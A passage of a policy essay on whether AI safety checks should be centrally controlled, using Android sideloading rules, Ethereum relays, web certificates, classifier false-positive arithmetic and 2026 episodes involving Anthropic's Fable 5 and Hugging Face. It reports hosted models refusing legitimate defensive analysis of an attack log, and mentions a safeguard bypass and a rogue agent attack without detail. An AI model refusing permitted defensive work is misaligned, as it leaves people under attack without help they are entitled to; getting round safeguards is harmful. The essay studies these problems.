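The registration rule fits badly with F-Droid, a volunteer-run store with about 3,800 free and open-source apps. Heise's *F-Droid* explains that the store's team inspects an app's public source code, compiles the app itself and usually signs it with F-Droid's own key. Users can trust that the app matches the published code without knowing who wrote it. F-Droid objected that it could not claim other people's apps as its own or force volunteers to register, and predicted that the rule would end the project in its present form. Ticong's (2025) *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under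 Google’s New Decree* reports that an F-Droid board member called the rule a "choke point".

More than 30 organisations, including the Free Software Foundation, the Tor Project and Proton, wrote to Google in February 2026. In their letter, which Nextcloud (2026) published in full, they object that Google would collect information on competitors' apps and could disable any app on every certified device. They also worry about developers in countries under sanctions, whom Google may not be allowed to register. The digital-rights group EFF, which also signed, argues that once Google controls which apps can be installed and holds a list of developers, governments will use that control and demand the list.

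The letter's claim that nobody has presented evidence that existing safeguards are insufficient is less convincing, because Google's ratio is evidence, though poor. LineageOS, an Android variant, took the more balanced view that fraud is a real problem and that control over developers is a convenient side effect of solving it this way. Holwerda (2026) quotes this view with approval in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification*.

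Google made several concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity document and share apps with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes an "advanced flow" that lets experienced users install unregistered apps. The user finds a setting in the developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The phone can then accept unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely.

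The wait is a sensible defense against phone scammers, who can talk a frightened victim through six menus in ten minutes but will find it harder to keep the victim frightened until the next day. Developers can avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer with ADB, a command-line tool.

Google began enforcing its Android developer registration rule on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but much more narrowly than it had planned. It had said that any app installed on a certified device in those countries would need a registered developer. The day before enforcement began, it clarified that the rule would first cover only participating stores. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) lists seven of these stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo, but not F-Droid.

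The rule will extend to the rest of the world from January 2027, again starting with those seven stores, and will spread to every source of apps over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installations. Few users will therefore notice the change, but that figure is not a good measure of the effect on small developers, whose apps may be numerous and still make up a tiny share of installations. F-Droid was still operating in late September and preparing its largest update in ten years, according to *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). The rule has not yet reached F-Droid, so its survival doesn't disprove its prediction.

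Google has not published figures on how much fraud the checks prevented in their first two months. The stage that covers only established stores will be a weak test of the checks anyway, because Google justifies them by citing malware from outside those stores.

For an ordinary owner of a certified phone, this is close to a chokepoint. Only Google can register developers, and it has discretion over accounts. Google also controls the advanced flow, which lets owners get round the check. The campaign site Keep Android Open points out that the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without changing the operating system, so it could lengthen the wait or remove the option. The site also says that there is no opt-out, but that stopped being true when the flow launched in August. LineageOS is not subject to the check because it ships without Google's services, although some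 banking apps won't run on such systems.

### Ethereum's relays

Computers called validators keep Ethereum's ledger, and about every 12 seconds the network picks one of them to add a block of payments. The order of payments within a block can be worth money, because somebody who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell after the purchase raises the price. Companies called builders assemble the most profitable blocks they can and pay validators to use them.

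A validator that saw the contents of a block could copy the builder's trades, and a builder could promise a payment and fail to make it. To prevent both, a relay receives the full block, checks that the block is valid and includes the promised payment, and shows the validator only a summary and the amount. Once the validator has signed the summary, the relay publishes the block.

The company Flashbots released free software to do this, MEV-Boost, for Ethereum's switch to validators in September 2022. Validators could ignore it, but those that did earned less. Within a few months, about 90% of blocks came through relays, and Flashbots ran by far the largest.

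That August, the US Treasury had imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes payments so that outsiders can't trace them. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and other people used it for privacy. Flashbots' relay refused blocks containing payments that involved the sanctioned addresses. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law required relays to do this. According to the monitoring site MEV Watch, 79% of new blocks on 21 November 2022 came through relays that filtered in this way.

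The other 21% of blocks could still include the payments. If each block has a 21% chance of accepting a payment, the average wait is about five blocks, or roughly a minute. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that delays for the affected payments rose by an average of 85% after the change to validators and relays. The filtering was almost useless as a barrier to North Korea, but it showed how quickly a network with thousands of validators could come to depend on a few companies' decisions.

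Competition reduced the filtering relays' share. MEV-Boost can take bids from several relays at once, and a validator can add one by changing a line in its settings. Flashbots published its relay's code, other groups opened relays without a filter, and the filtering relays' share fell to 47% in early 2023 and roughly a third by the middle of that year. But some of the filtering moved to the builders. At the start of 2024, Wahrstätter estimated that builders who left out sanctioned payments were making about 70% of the blocks that came through MEV-Boost. Users therefore lost much of the benefit of having a choice of relays, because a relay without a filter can't restore a payment that the builder left out.

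The Treasury lifted the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, after a court ruled that the department could not sanction the service's self-running code. Sanctions on other addresses remain, but the filters have much less to refuse than in 2022. The share of blocks that pass through filtering relays therefore no longer measures how hard it is to use the network.

Inclusion lists are meant to make access independent of anyone's goodwill. Ethereum's developers chose a version of them for a future upgrade called Hegotá. In this version, the network picks 16 validators for each block, and each publishes a short list of valid payments it has seen waiting. The builder must include the listed payments if there is room. Other validators vote against a block that leaves them out, so it doesn't become part of the ledger.

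A payment gets onto a list if at least one of the 16 validators is willing to include it. If 79% of all validators refused to list a payment, the chance that all 16 would refuse is 0.79<sup>16</sup>, or about 2%, so the payment would get onto a list about 98% of the time. Without lists, if 79% of blocks were filtered, the payment would have a 21% chance of getting into the next block. The design creates a legal risk for validators that think their government forbids a payment, because they would have to vote for blocks that contain it or vote against valid blocks.

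### Web certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that it has reached the bank and not someone intercepting the connection. The site presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular key belongs to that web address. If the authority is on the browser maker's list of trusted authorities, the browser accepts the certificate and then encrypts the connection.

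No general law requires websites to have certificates, but browser makers gradually made them compulsory in practice. They limited new features, such as access to a phone's location, to encrypted sites. In 2017 Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. According to Google, 30–45% of the pages Chrome users loaded in 2015 were encrypted, rising to 95–99% by about 2020. In October 2025 Google announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before opening unencrypted public sites.

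This would have been a serious burden on small websites if certificates had still cost money and an afternoon's work. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that Mozilla, EFF and others helped to start, began issuing free ones in late 2015. Its system works without staff:

1. Software on the website's server asks for a certificate for an address, such as example.org.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code.
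3. The software puts the code at a set place on the site, or in the public records for the address.
4. Let's Encrypt looks for the code from several points on the internet, and issues the certificate if it is there.

The procedure became an open standard that other certificate authorities also offer, so a website can usually switch authorities by editing a setting. New authorities can also enter the market. In 2015, browsers did not yet trust Let's Encrypt, so IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for it until they did.

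Certificate authorities can be careless or suffer break-ins. In 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used one to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Any authority can issue a certificate for any address, so Google's choice of a careful supplier did not protect its users.

Public logs make false certificates visible. An authority submits each certificate to these logs, which only allow additions. The log's software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each certificate, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is among a billion in the log, the software supplies only about 30 hashes, because halving a billion about 30 times leaves one. Chrome has required logging for new certificates since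 2018. A bank can now watch the logs and find a false certificate in its name, although somebody may already have used it.

Control of the web is still concentrated in the lists of trusted certificate authorities that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep for their browsers. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after years of errors by Entrust. Most visitors' browsers would reject those certificates, so Entrust had little prospect of selling them, and it sold its certificate business the next year. The errors were well documented in public, but Google could still end a supplier's business without a court or a regulator because it had the world's most popular browser.

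Google has given up some of this power. Until 2022, Chrome required every certificate to appear in at least one log that Google ran. It now requires logs from at least two operators, none of which has to be Google. Power is also concentrated in Let's Encrypt, which issues more than half of the web's certificates, but websites could leave it much more easily than they could leave Chrome.

### Which design features went with single-company control

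These four cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to establish a cause, but they are evidence against the idea that an open standard is enough to prevent control by a single company. UEFI is a published specification that anyone may implement, yet Linux still needs Microsoft's signature because Microsoft's certificate came installed on the machines. Control depends more on whose key is installed by default and whether a second organisation can get its own accepted on the same terms.

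On PCs and Android, the company that gained control already had a product that manufacturers needed. Microsoft required the check for the Windows logo, and Google required it for Android certification. Flashbots had no such product to withhold. It led because it was first to offer good software, and its lead shrank once other relays offered validators similar bids without a filter. Browser makers do have a product that others need, but there are four of them, and a website needs only one certificate authority that all four accept.

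Having several suppliers helped only at the step where refusals happened. Ethereum gained more relays, but builders were the ones filtering transactions, and the web has many certificate authorities, but browser makers decide which ones to trust. A law that licensed five AI evaluators would have the same weakness if all five had to use one company's classifier to decide what was dangerous.

Google can change the way to bypass Android's check in an update, but a PC owner who has switched off Secure Boot or installed another key doesn't need Microsoft's continued consent. The option to bypass Secure Boot was best protected when Microsoft's rules required every PC maker to provide it. An AI law could directly require the operator to provide a similar option, at least for checks that mainly protect the user. This would make less sense for checks that protect other people, since an attacker would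 use the option to bypass them.

Let's Encrypt had been issuing free website certificates for more than a year when Chrome began warning users about unencrypted pages. If the warnings had come first, many small sites would probably have moved to large hosting companies that included a certificate in the price. A small AI developer might similarly give up its own model if safety tests were expensive.

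### Where the comparison with AI fails

Any two correct programs that check a file's signature against the same key will agree on whether it is valid, whoever wrote them. Let's Encrypt's check is almost as definite, because it tests whether a random code appears on the website. An Ethereum relay checks for addresses on a list.

Attackers and defenders can send an AI model the same request, so the request alone doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Two competent classifiers will disagree about some requests even if their makers are aiming at the same policy. If an AI company changed its classifier, different customers would complain, whereas a website can change its certificate authority without visitors noticing.

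Public logs are also much less effective for AI safety checks. A bank can immediately recognise a false certificate in its name, but someone reading a log of blocked AI requests would have to decide again whether each request should have been blocked. The log would also expose people's requests, which may be private or explain how to make a weapon.

The older checks avoided this difficulty by not judging whether something was safe. They are easy to standardise because they cover so little. Let's Encrypt certifies that somebody controls an address, so a site that imitates a bank can get a certificate for its own misleading address. Google confirms who wrote an app without reviewing what the app does. BlackLotus used a bootloader that was authentic but unsafe.

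Parts of an AI safety regime could work the same way. A computer can check whether a model file is the one an evaluator tested, whether a report carries that evaluator's signature, or whether a customer has passed an identity check for trusted access. Several companies could run these checks using an open standard and get the same answers. Somebody would still have to decide what the evaluator should test and which result is good enough.

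## What happens when a single safety check makes mistakes or is ordered shut?

A check that judges whether a request is dangerous will sometimes get it wrong, and two episodes in the summer of 2026 illustrate the consequences. In June, a reported weakness in Anthropic's safeguards led the US government to restrict two of its models, and every user lost access for about two and a half weeks. In July, safeguards on hosted models stopped the victim of a cyberattack from using those models to investigate the attack. One company's control made the June shutdown much worse, but the July refusals would probably have happened with any filter that couldn't tell attackers from defenders, however many companies ran one.

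### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Project Glasswing partners. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable, the user got a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and reported at launch that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions.

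A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. But at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using either model without a government licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

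Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A provider that had collected every user's passport details could have kept serving its American customers. Orders like this one give companies a reason to demand identification even from people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

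Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The government also told Anthropic that it believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. This was plausible, because Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief test, towards a method that would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that Kessler maintained the rules didn't require them to.

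Anthropic disagreed about the size of the danger. It examined the report that it believed had prompted the order, and found that weaker models already on the market could match the results. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Outsiders can't settle who was right about the risk, since the government published no evidence. Anthropic has the better case on the process, because a company that gets no details of a security concern can't fix it quickly, and its competitors can't learn from it.

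Export-law specialists also doubted that the department had the authority, because people use these models over the internet and the regulations don't generally treat that as an export. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams".

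Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards returned before the one built for the public. This order is defensible because officials knew who the approved users were, but it also meant officials chose which companies could use the strongest tool to defend themselves.

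Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and service resumed the next day.

Anthropic had to promise more than a better classifier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. According to Fortune (2026), he described the talks as a way to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than closing one gap in a filter. Kessler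 later told the House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review in June's executive order.

Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Their constituents could still use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, so the suspension was only a nuisance for most people. But if a law had required every AI request to go through one company's classifier, a similar order to that company would have stopped all the models that depended on it.

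### Hugging Face and the models that wouldn't help

After the July attack on its systems, Hugging Face used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. The hosted models that its security team tried first blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. During that analysis, none of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

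PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes a later account in which Hugging Face identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused "a large part of that work", though apparently not all of it. Fable's blocked requests usually go to an Opus model, but that didn't solve the problem here because Opus was refusing requests too.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. David Sacks went further. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as concluding that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business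 depends on open models, but the refusals did happen.

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but that the industry should put more effort into responsible use than into making the tool itself safe. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, observes that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied GLM-5.2 to Hugging Face, an American company, while it was under attack. Hugging Face could have tried an American open model instead, though probably a weaker one.

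OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, announced on 21 July that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026). Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about whether safeguards were hindering security work. They also quote an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who wanted providers to control which customers get which capabilities rather than simply remove the guardrails.

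A company under attack can't wait for a vetting programme to process its application. The programmes also had gaps. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that Anthropic kept records of Fable conversations, which is a problem when they include customers' passwords.

Anthropic has since changed several of these things:

- On 21 August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it promised to extend its vetting programme to Mythos-class models. It also began offering Mythos inside a security product that returns only the findings and suggested patches, so that customers get the defensive result without direct access to the model. The announcement does not mention Hugging Face.
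- The next version of Fable lets ordinary users search for software flaws. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic estimates that users of its programming tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.
- Eligible business customers can now use Fable without Anthropic retaining their data.

The 60% figure reflects more than accuracy, because part of the drop comes from permitting a task that Anthropic used to block. When a user asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit or to test a network by attacking it, the model still hands the request to an Opus model. It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 would read a log full of live exploits.

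### Why most blocks are mistakes

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong nearly every time it blocks a request, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

- Harmful requests stopped: 99% of 1,000 = 990
- Harmless requests blocked: 1% of 9,999,000 = 99,990
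- Share of blocks that are correct: 990 ÷ 100,980, or about 1%

Raising the catch rate hardly helps, since there are only 10 more harmful requests to catch. For half the blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,000.

Tightening the filter can block a very large number of harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Say a stricter setting catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. It stops 9 more harmful requests and blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 22,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That may be worthwhile if any of the nine could help someone start an epidemic, but it isn't if they would only have revealed minor software flaws that weaker models can find anyway. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with its June classifier, but outsiders don't have the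 numbers to judge it.

The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. If security staff sent 100,000 of the 10 million requests and nearly all the mistakes affected their requests, the classifier would refuse almost everything they asked, while other users would notice nothing. Hugging Face's team was in a similar position.

A second check can remove many of the errors. Suppose the provider runs a slower classifier on only the 100,980 blocked requests, and this classifier is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. About 980 harmful requests then stay blocked, along with 1,000 harmless ones. About half the blocks are now correct, but 10 more harmful requests get through. Appeals to a human reviewer could also correct wrongful blocks, though more slowly.

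The number of companies doesn't change any of this. Ten providers with a million requests each would together block the same 99,990 harmless requests.

### What happens when every check makes the same mistake

The number of independent checks matters when a blocked person tries again elsewhere. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats this as a severe bottleneck, in which the same errors repeatedly affect the same people.

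Suppose the same 10 million requests are made, but there are five providers, all open to everyone. Anyone refused by one provider tries the other four. Each classifier has the same error rates as before.

| Arrangement | Harmless requests refused everywhere | Harmful requests answered somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All five providers share one classifier | 99,990 | 10 |
| Five classifiers with unrelated errors | Almost none | 49 |
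| All five share a check that takes a majority vote of three classifiers with unrelated errors | About 3,000 | Fewer than 1 |

Using five different checks almost eliminates the harm to innocent users, but it also gives attackers five chances to get through. A single shared check is safer in this respect, which people who worry about concentration tend to leave out.

That advantage lasts only until somebody finds a dependable way past the shared check, which then works at all five providers. How much this matters depends on whom the check protects. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one provider's filter to fail, so having sound filters at the other four does little to stop them. But some filters protect a provider's own users, for example by stopping an agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A flaw in a shared filter of this kind exposes the customers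 of all five providers instead of just one.

Real classifiers' mistakes are correlated, so the actual figures for five providers would lie somewhere between the first two rows. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

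Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When every employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, if the 20 rankings had been random and unrelated, and 75% if all the employers had used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't all error. The experiments used exam questions and résumés, not requests to a safety filter.

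Ng recounts in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* how his team tried to run a security review of its own open-source project with Fable 5 and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither did it properly, as one stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. Two companies with separate safeguards had made the same mistake. A single anecdote proves little, but any two filters would have the same trouble telling a defender from an attacker.

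Shared parts are another likely cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that exclusion gets worse when many organisations use the same underlying model, or models trained on the same data. Five guardrail companies that started from Meta's free Llama Guard might therefore differ less than their brands suggest.

The theoretical case against monoculture goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). The paper proved that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would otherwise use alone. This can happen without any unexpected shock or breakdown. If employers judge applicants separately, a good applicant whom one overlooks may still get a job from another.

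Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, so monoculture only changes which ten. This argument is good for hiring but weak for safety filters, which don't have a fixed number of answers to share out. Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture does exclude more people if every employer takes anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. A safety classifier works like that, since it lets through every request that scores as safe enough.

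Their other suggestion, more useful here, is that a central system can combine several algorithms into one, as in the majority vote in the table, and so keep much of the benefit of variety. They are unsure whether this is practical. For safety checks, it would require classifiers that fail in different ways, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest those may be hard to find.

### The CrowdStrike outage

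The best-known recent failure of a shared security product happened outside AI, at CrowdStrike, which sells software that watches business computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its Windows customers an update containing a rule that needed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory beyond the end of the input data, which crashed Windows.

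Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included ones that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, not counting Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

No general law required these companies to buy from CrowdStrike, and businesses that used a competitor's product kept working. If one had required every Windows computer to run CrowdStrike's software, the faulty update could have reached more than 100 times as many machines.

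CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet installed it, but those that were already crashing often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of the affected software to come back online.

### Can a single operator fix mistakes faster?

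A strong advantage of a central check is that the operator can repair it once for everybody, without anyone else having to install anything. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier, which for two months had been sending users to a weaker model over ordinary health questions. In the company's own tests, reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If a hundred organisations had each run their own copy of the old classifier, each would have had to find the fault or fetch the correction, and some never would have. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to detect when every outcome comes from one algorithm.

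CrowdStrike's faulty update was hard to fix because it disabled the machines that needed the repair. A classifier on a provider's own servers doesn't have that problem, because a wrong refusal leaves the user's computer working. A compulsory check built into every phone or PC would be much more exposed to it. Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it hit, and stopped when they crashed, it would have affected only about 85,000. The company later adopted staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

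But an operator that can improve a check for everyone overnight can also make it worse overnight. Anthropic's June classifier closed a gap and blocked more harmless programming work in the same update, and programmers could not stay on the old version. How soon an operator fixes such errors depends partly on whether its customers can leave. Anthropic had a reason to loosen its safeguards, because customers were complaining and could switch to GLM-5.2. The operator of a compulsory check would hear the same complaints from users who could not switch.

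If ten companies each ran their own equally accurate filter, the roughly 100,000 mistaken blocks would remain, and the companies would still have to decide how many harmless requests to block for each harmful one they stop. Any imperfect filter has these problems. Central control adds the risk that a person gets the same refusal everywhere, that one bad update reaches all users at once, and that a single order cuts off everyone's access.

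The June suspension was mostly a problem of central control. Fable's users lost access because one company controlled the model, and licensing ten different classifiers would not have changed that. To keep access, they would have needed a copy of the model, or a good enough substitute, that the order didn't cover. The government's method also mattered. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Such a letter is most effective when one company controls something that nobody else can supply.

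A wider choice of hosted models might not have helped Hugging Face, since ten models with similar filters might all have refused. The investigation got moving because the team had a capable model it could run without any provider's filter, which is also what an attacker would want.

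## Can optional safety layers built on open standards protect people?

Optional safety layers can protect the people who adopt them, and email has relied on them for almost 30 years. They protect other people only if the adopter is someone an attacker depends on, such as a company that makes DNA to order. Even then, one company that declines to adopt them can undo much of the protection the others provide.

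The design starts with a published specification that anyone may use to build the layer. Several organisations build it independently, so a programming error by one doesn't affect everybody. Users choose among these versions and can switch later. The results are portable, so an agent that has passed one company's identity check can show the proof to another company instead of starting again.

A layer that lacks any of these parts can still trap its users, as Linux's dependence on Microsoft under Secure Boot shows. People will also hesitate to leave a wallet, even one with many rivals, if leaving means their agent loses its record of honest payments.

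### A wallet warning or a network rule

*Lets talk about AI*, a short post on the Ethereum Research forum, proposes two AI checks. When a developer publishes a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain that can handle payments automatically), an open-source AI model would analyse it for up to several days and rate it green, yellow or red. When a user is about to make a payment, AI would run the transaction in advance and explain where the money is going and what could go wrong. Randomly chosen computers on the network would each run the model, and a two-thirds majority would settle the result.

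The stated aim is to shut out bad actors, including North Korean hackers. But the first version described in the post would only rate contracts and help users understand their payments. It isn't clear whether the network would refuse a contract rated red.

The safety layer is optional if the network only publishes ratings. A wallet can then show a warning, and the user can override it or choose a wallet that uses someone else's ratings. An honest developer whose contract is wrongly rated red loses some customers. If the network refuses contracts rated red, the layer is compulsory, and the same mistake keeps the product off Ethereum even if customers want to use it.

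The two-thirds vote wouldn't correct such a mistake. Computers that run the same model on the same contract should give the same answer, so their agreement shows that they ran the model honestly, not that the model was right. Because the model is open source, a thief could also run it privately and adjust a malicious contract until the model rated it green.

A network rule has one advantage over a warning, since it also covers people who ignore warnings or use a wallet that has none. But for a check this fallible, I expect a warning to be the better choice, because a user who sees a mistaken warning can get a second opinion.

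### Draft standards for AI agents

Developers propose shared standards for Ethereum wallets and applications in documents called ERCs. Three of them split the job of controlling an AI agent. ERC-8004 covers registration, which gives the agent an identity on the blockchain. ERC-8126 covers verification and gives the agent a risk score. ERC-8196 covers spending and lets a wallet carry out an agent's action only if the action fits the owner's policy. ERC-8004 and ERC-8196 are drafts that may still change, and *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) calls ERC-8004 "proposed".

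Under the spending standard published by Ethereum, the owner's policy must name the agent, the actions it may take, the contracts it may and may not deal with, the most it may spend in one transaction, and the policy's start and end dates. The owner can revoke the policy at any time. Each entry in the activity log includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so later tampering can be detected.

A daily spending limit is optional, which looks like a mistake. If an owner caps each payment at $20 but sets no daily limit, a hijacked agent could make one payment in every block, or about 7,200 a day, and spend $144,000 a day. A daily limit could reduce that to $100.

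The standard is also only partly optional. Nobody has to use an ERC-8196 wallet, but a wallet that follows the standard must check the agent's registration under ERC-8004 and its risk score under ERC-8126. Owners can choose how risky a score they will accept, but they can't choose a rival scoring standard. The security notes also require wallets to reject an agent with certain warning signs, even if its overall score is acceptable. One of those signs is strong evidence of automation, and because AI agents are automated by definition, this could exclude many honest ones.

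If most shops required such wallets, the scores could become a chokepoint, just as a wallet blocklist could, even though the standard is open.

Consensys (2026), the company behind the MetaMask wallet, wants the US government to build on standards like these. In a comment to NIST on 9 March 2026, it argued that the main danger with agents is abuse of the authority people give them. An agent with permission to spend can cause a loss by making a mistake, even if nobody has hacked it. Consensys asked NIST to treat an agent with unrestricted control of its owner's keys differently from one with limited permissions that the owner can revoke.

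Its larger worry was that NIST might write guidance without hearing from open-source developers, and that only large, integrated platforms could then comply. That would create "a monoculture of safety implementations" that is less resilient than a variety of compatible ones. Consensys has a commercial interest, since the building blocks it recommends include its own MetaMask accounts and toolkit.

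The argument is still good for spending limits. Two correct programs will give the same answer on whether a payment exceeds $20, so variety doesn't reduce accuracy, and a bug in one program leaves users of the other safe. The argument is weaker for classifiers that assess danger, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

### Ball's plan for opt-in certification

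A spending limit mostly protects the person who sets it. An optional scheme has to offer AI developers something in return for protecting strangers, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protection from lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that has promoted bills based on similar ideas.

The plan works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
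2. A developer that wants certification picks a certifier, meets its published safety and security standards, and undergoes an audit every year.
3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for damages.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the certifier's rules, or if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a phone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks general-purpose AI will have even more uses than a phone line. Ball also argues that lawsuits would be especially hard on open-weight models. A developer could always have kept more control by keeping its model closed, so a court might find it careless for releasing an open one, whatever else it did.

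The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball's examples include a model that escapes from an internal test, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July attack.

Competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient, because developers pay them and can go elsewhere. Ball proposes a collective penalty to counter this. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and B's poorly supervised model then causes major harm. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, in which case both companies lose their legal protection. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

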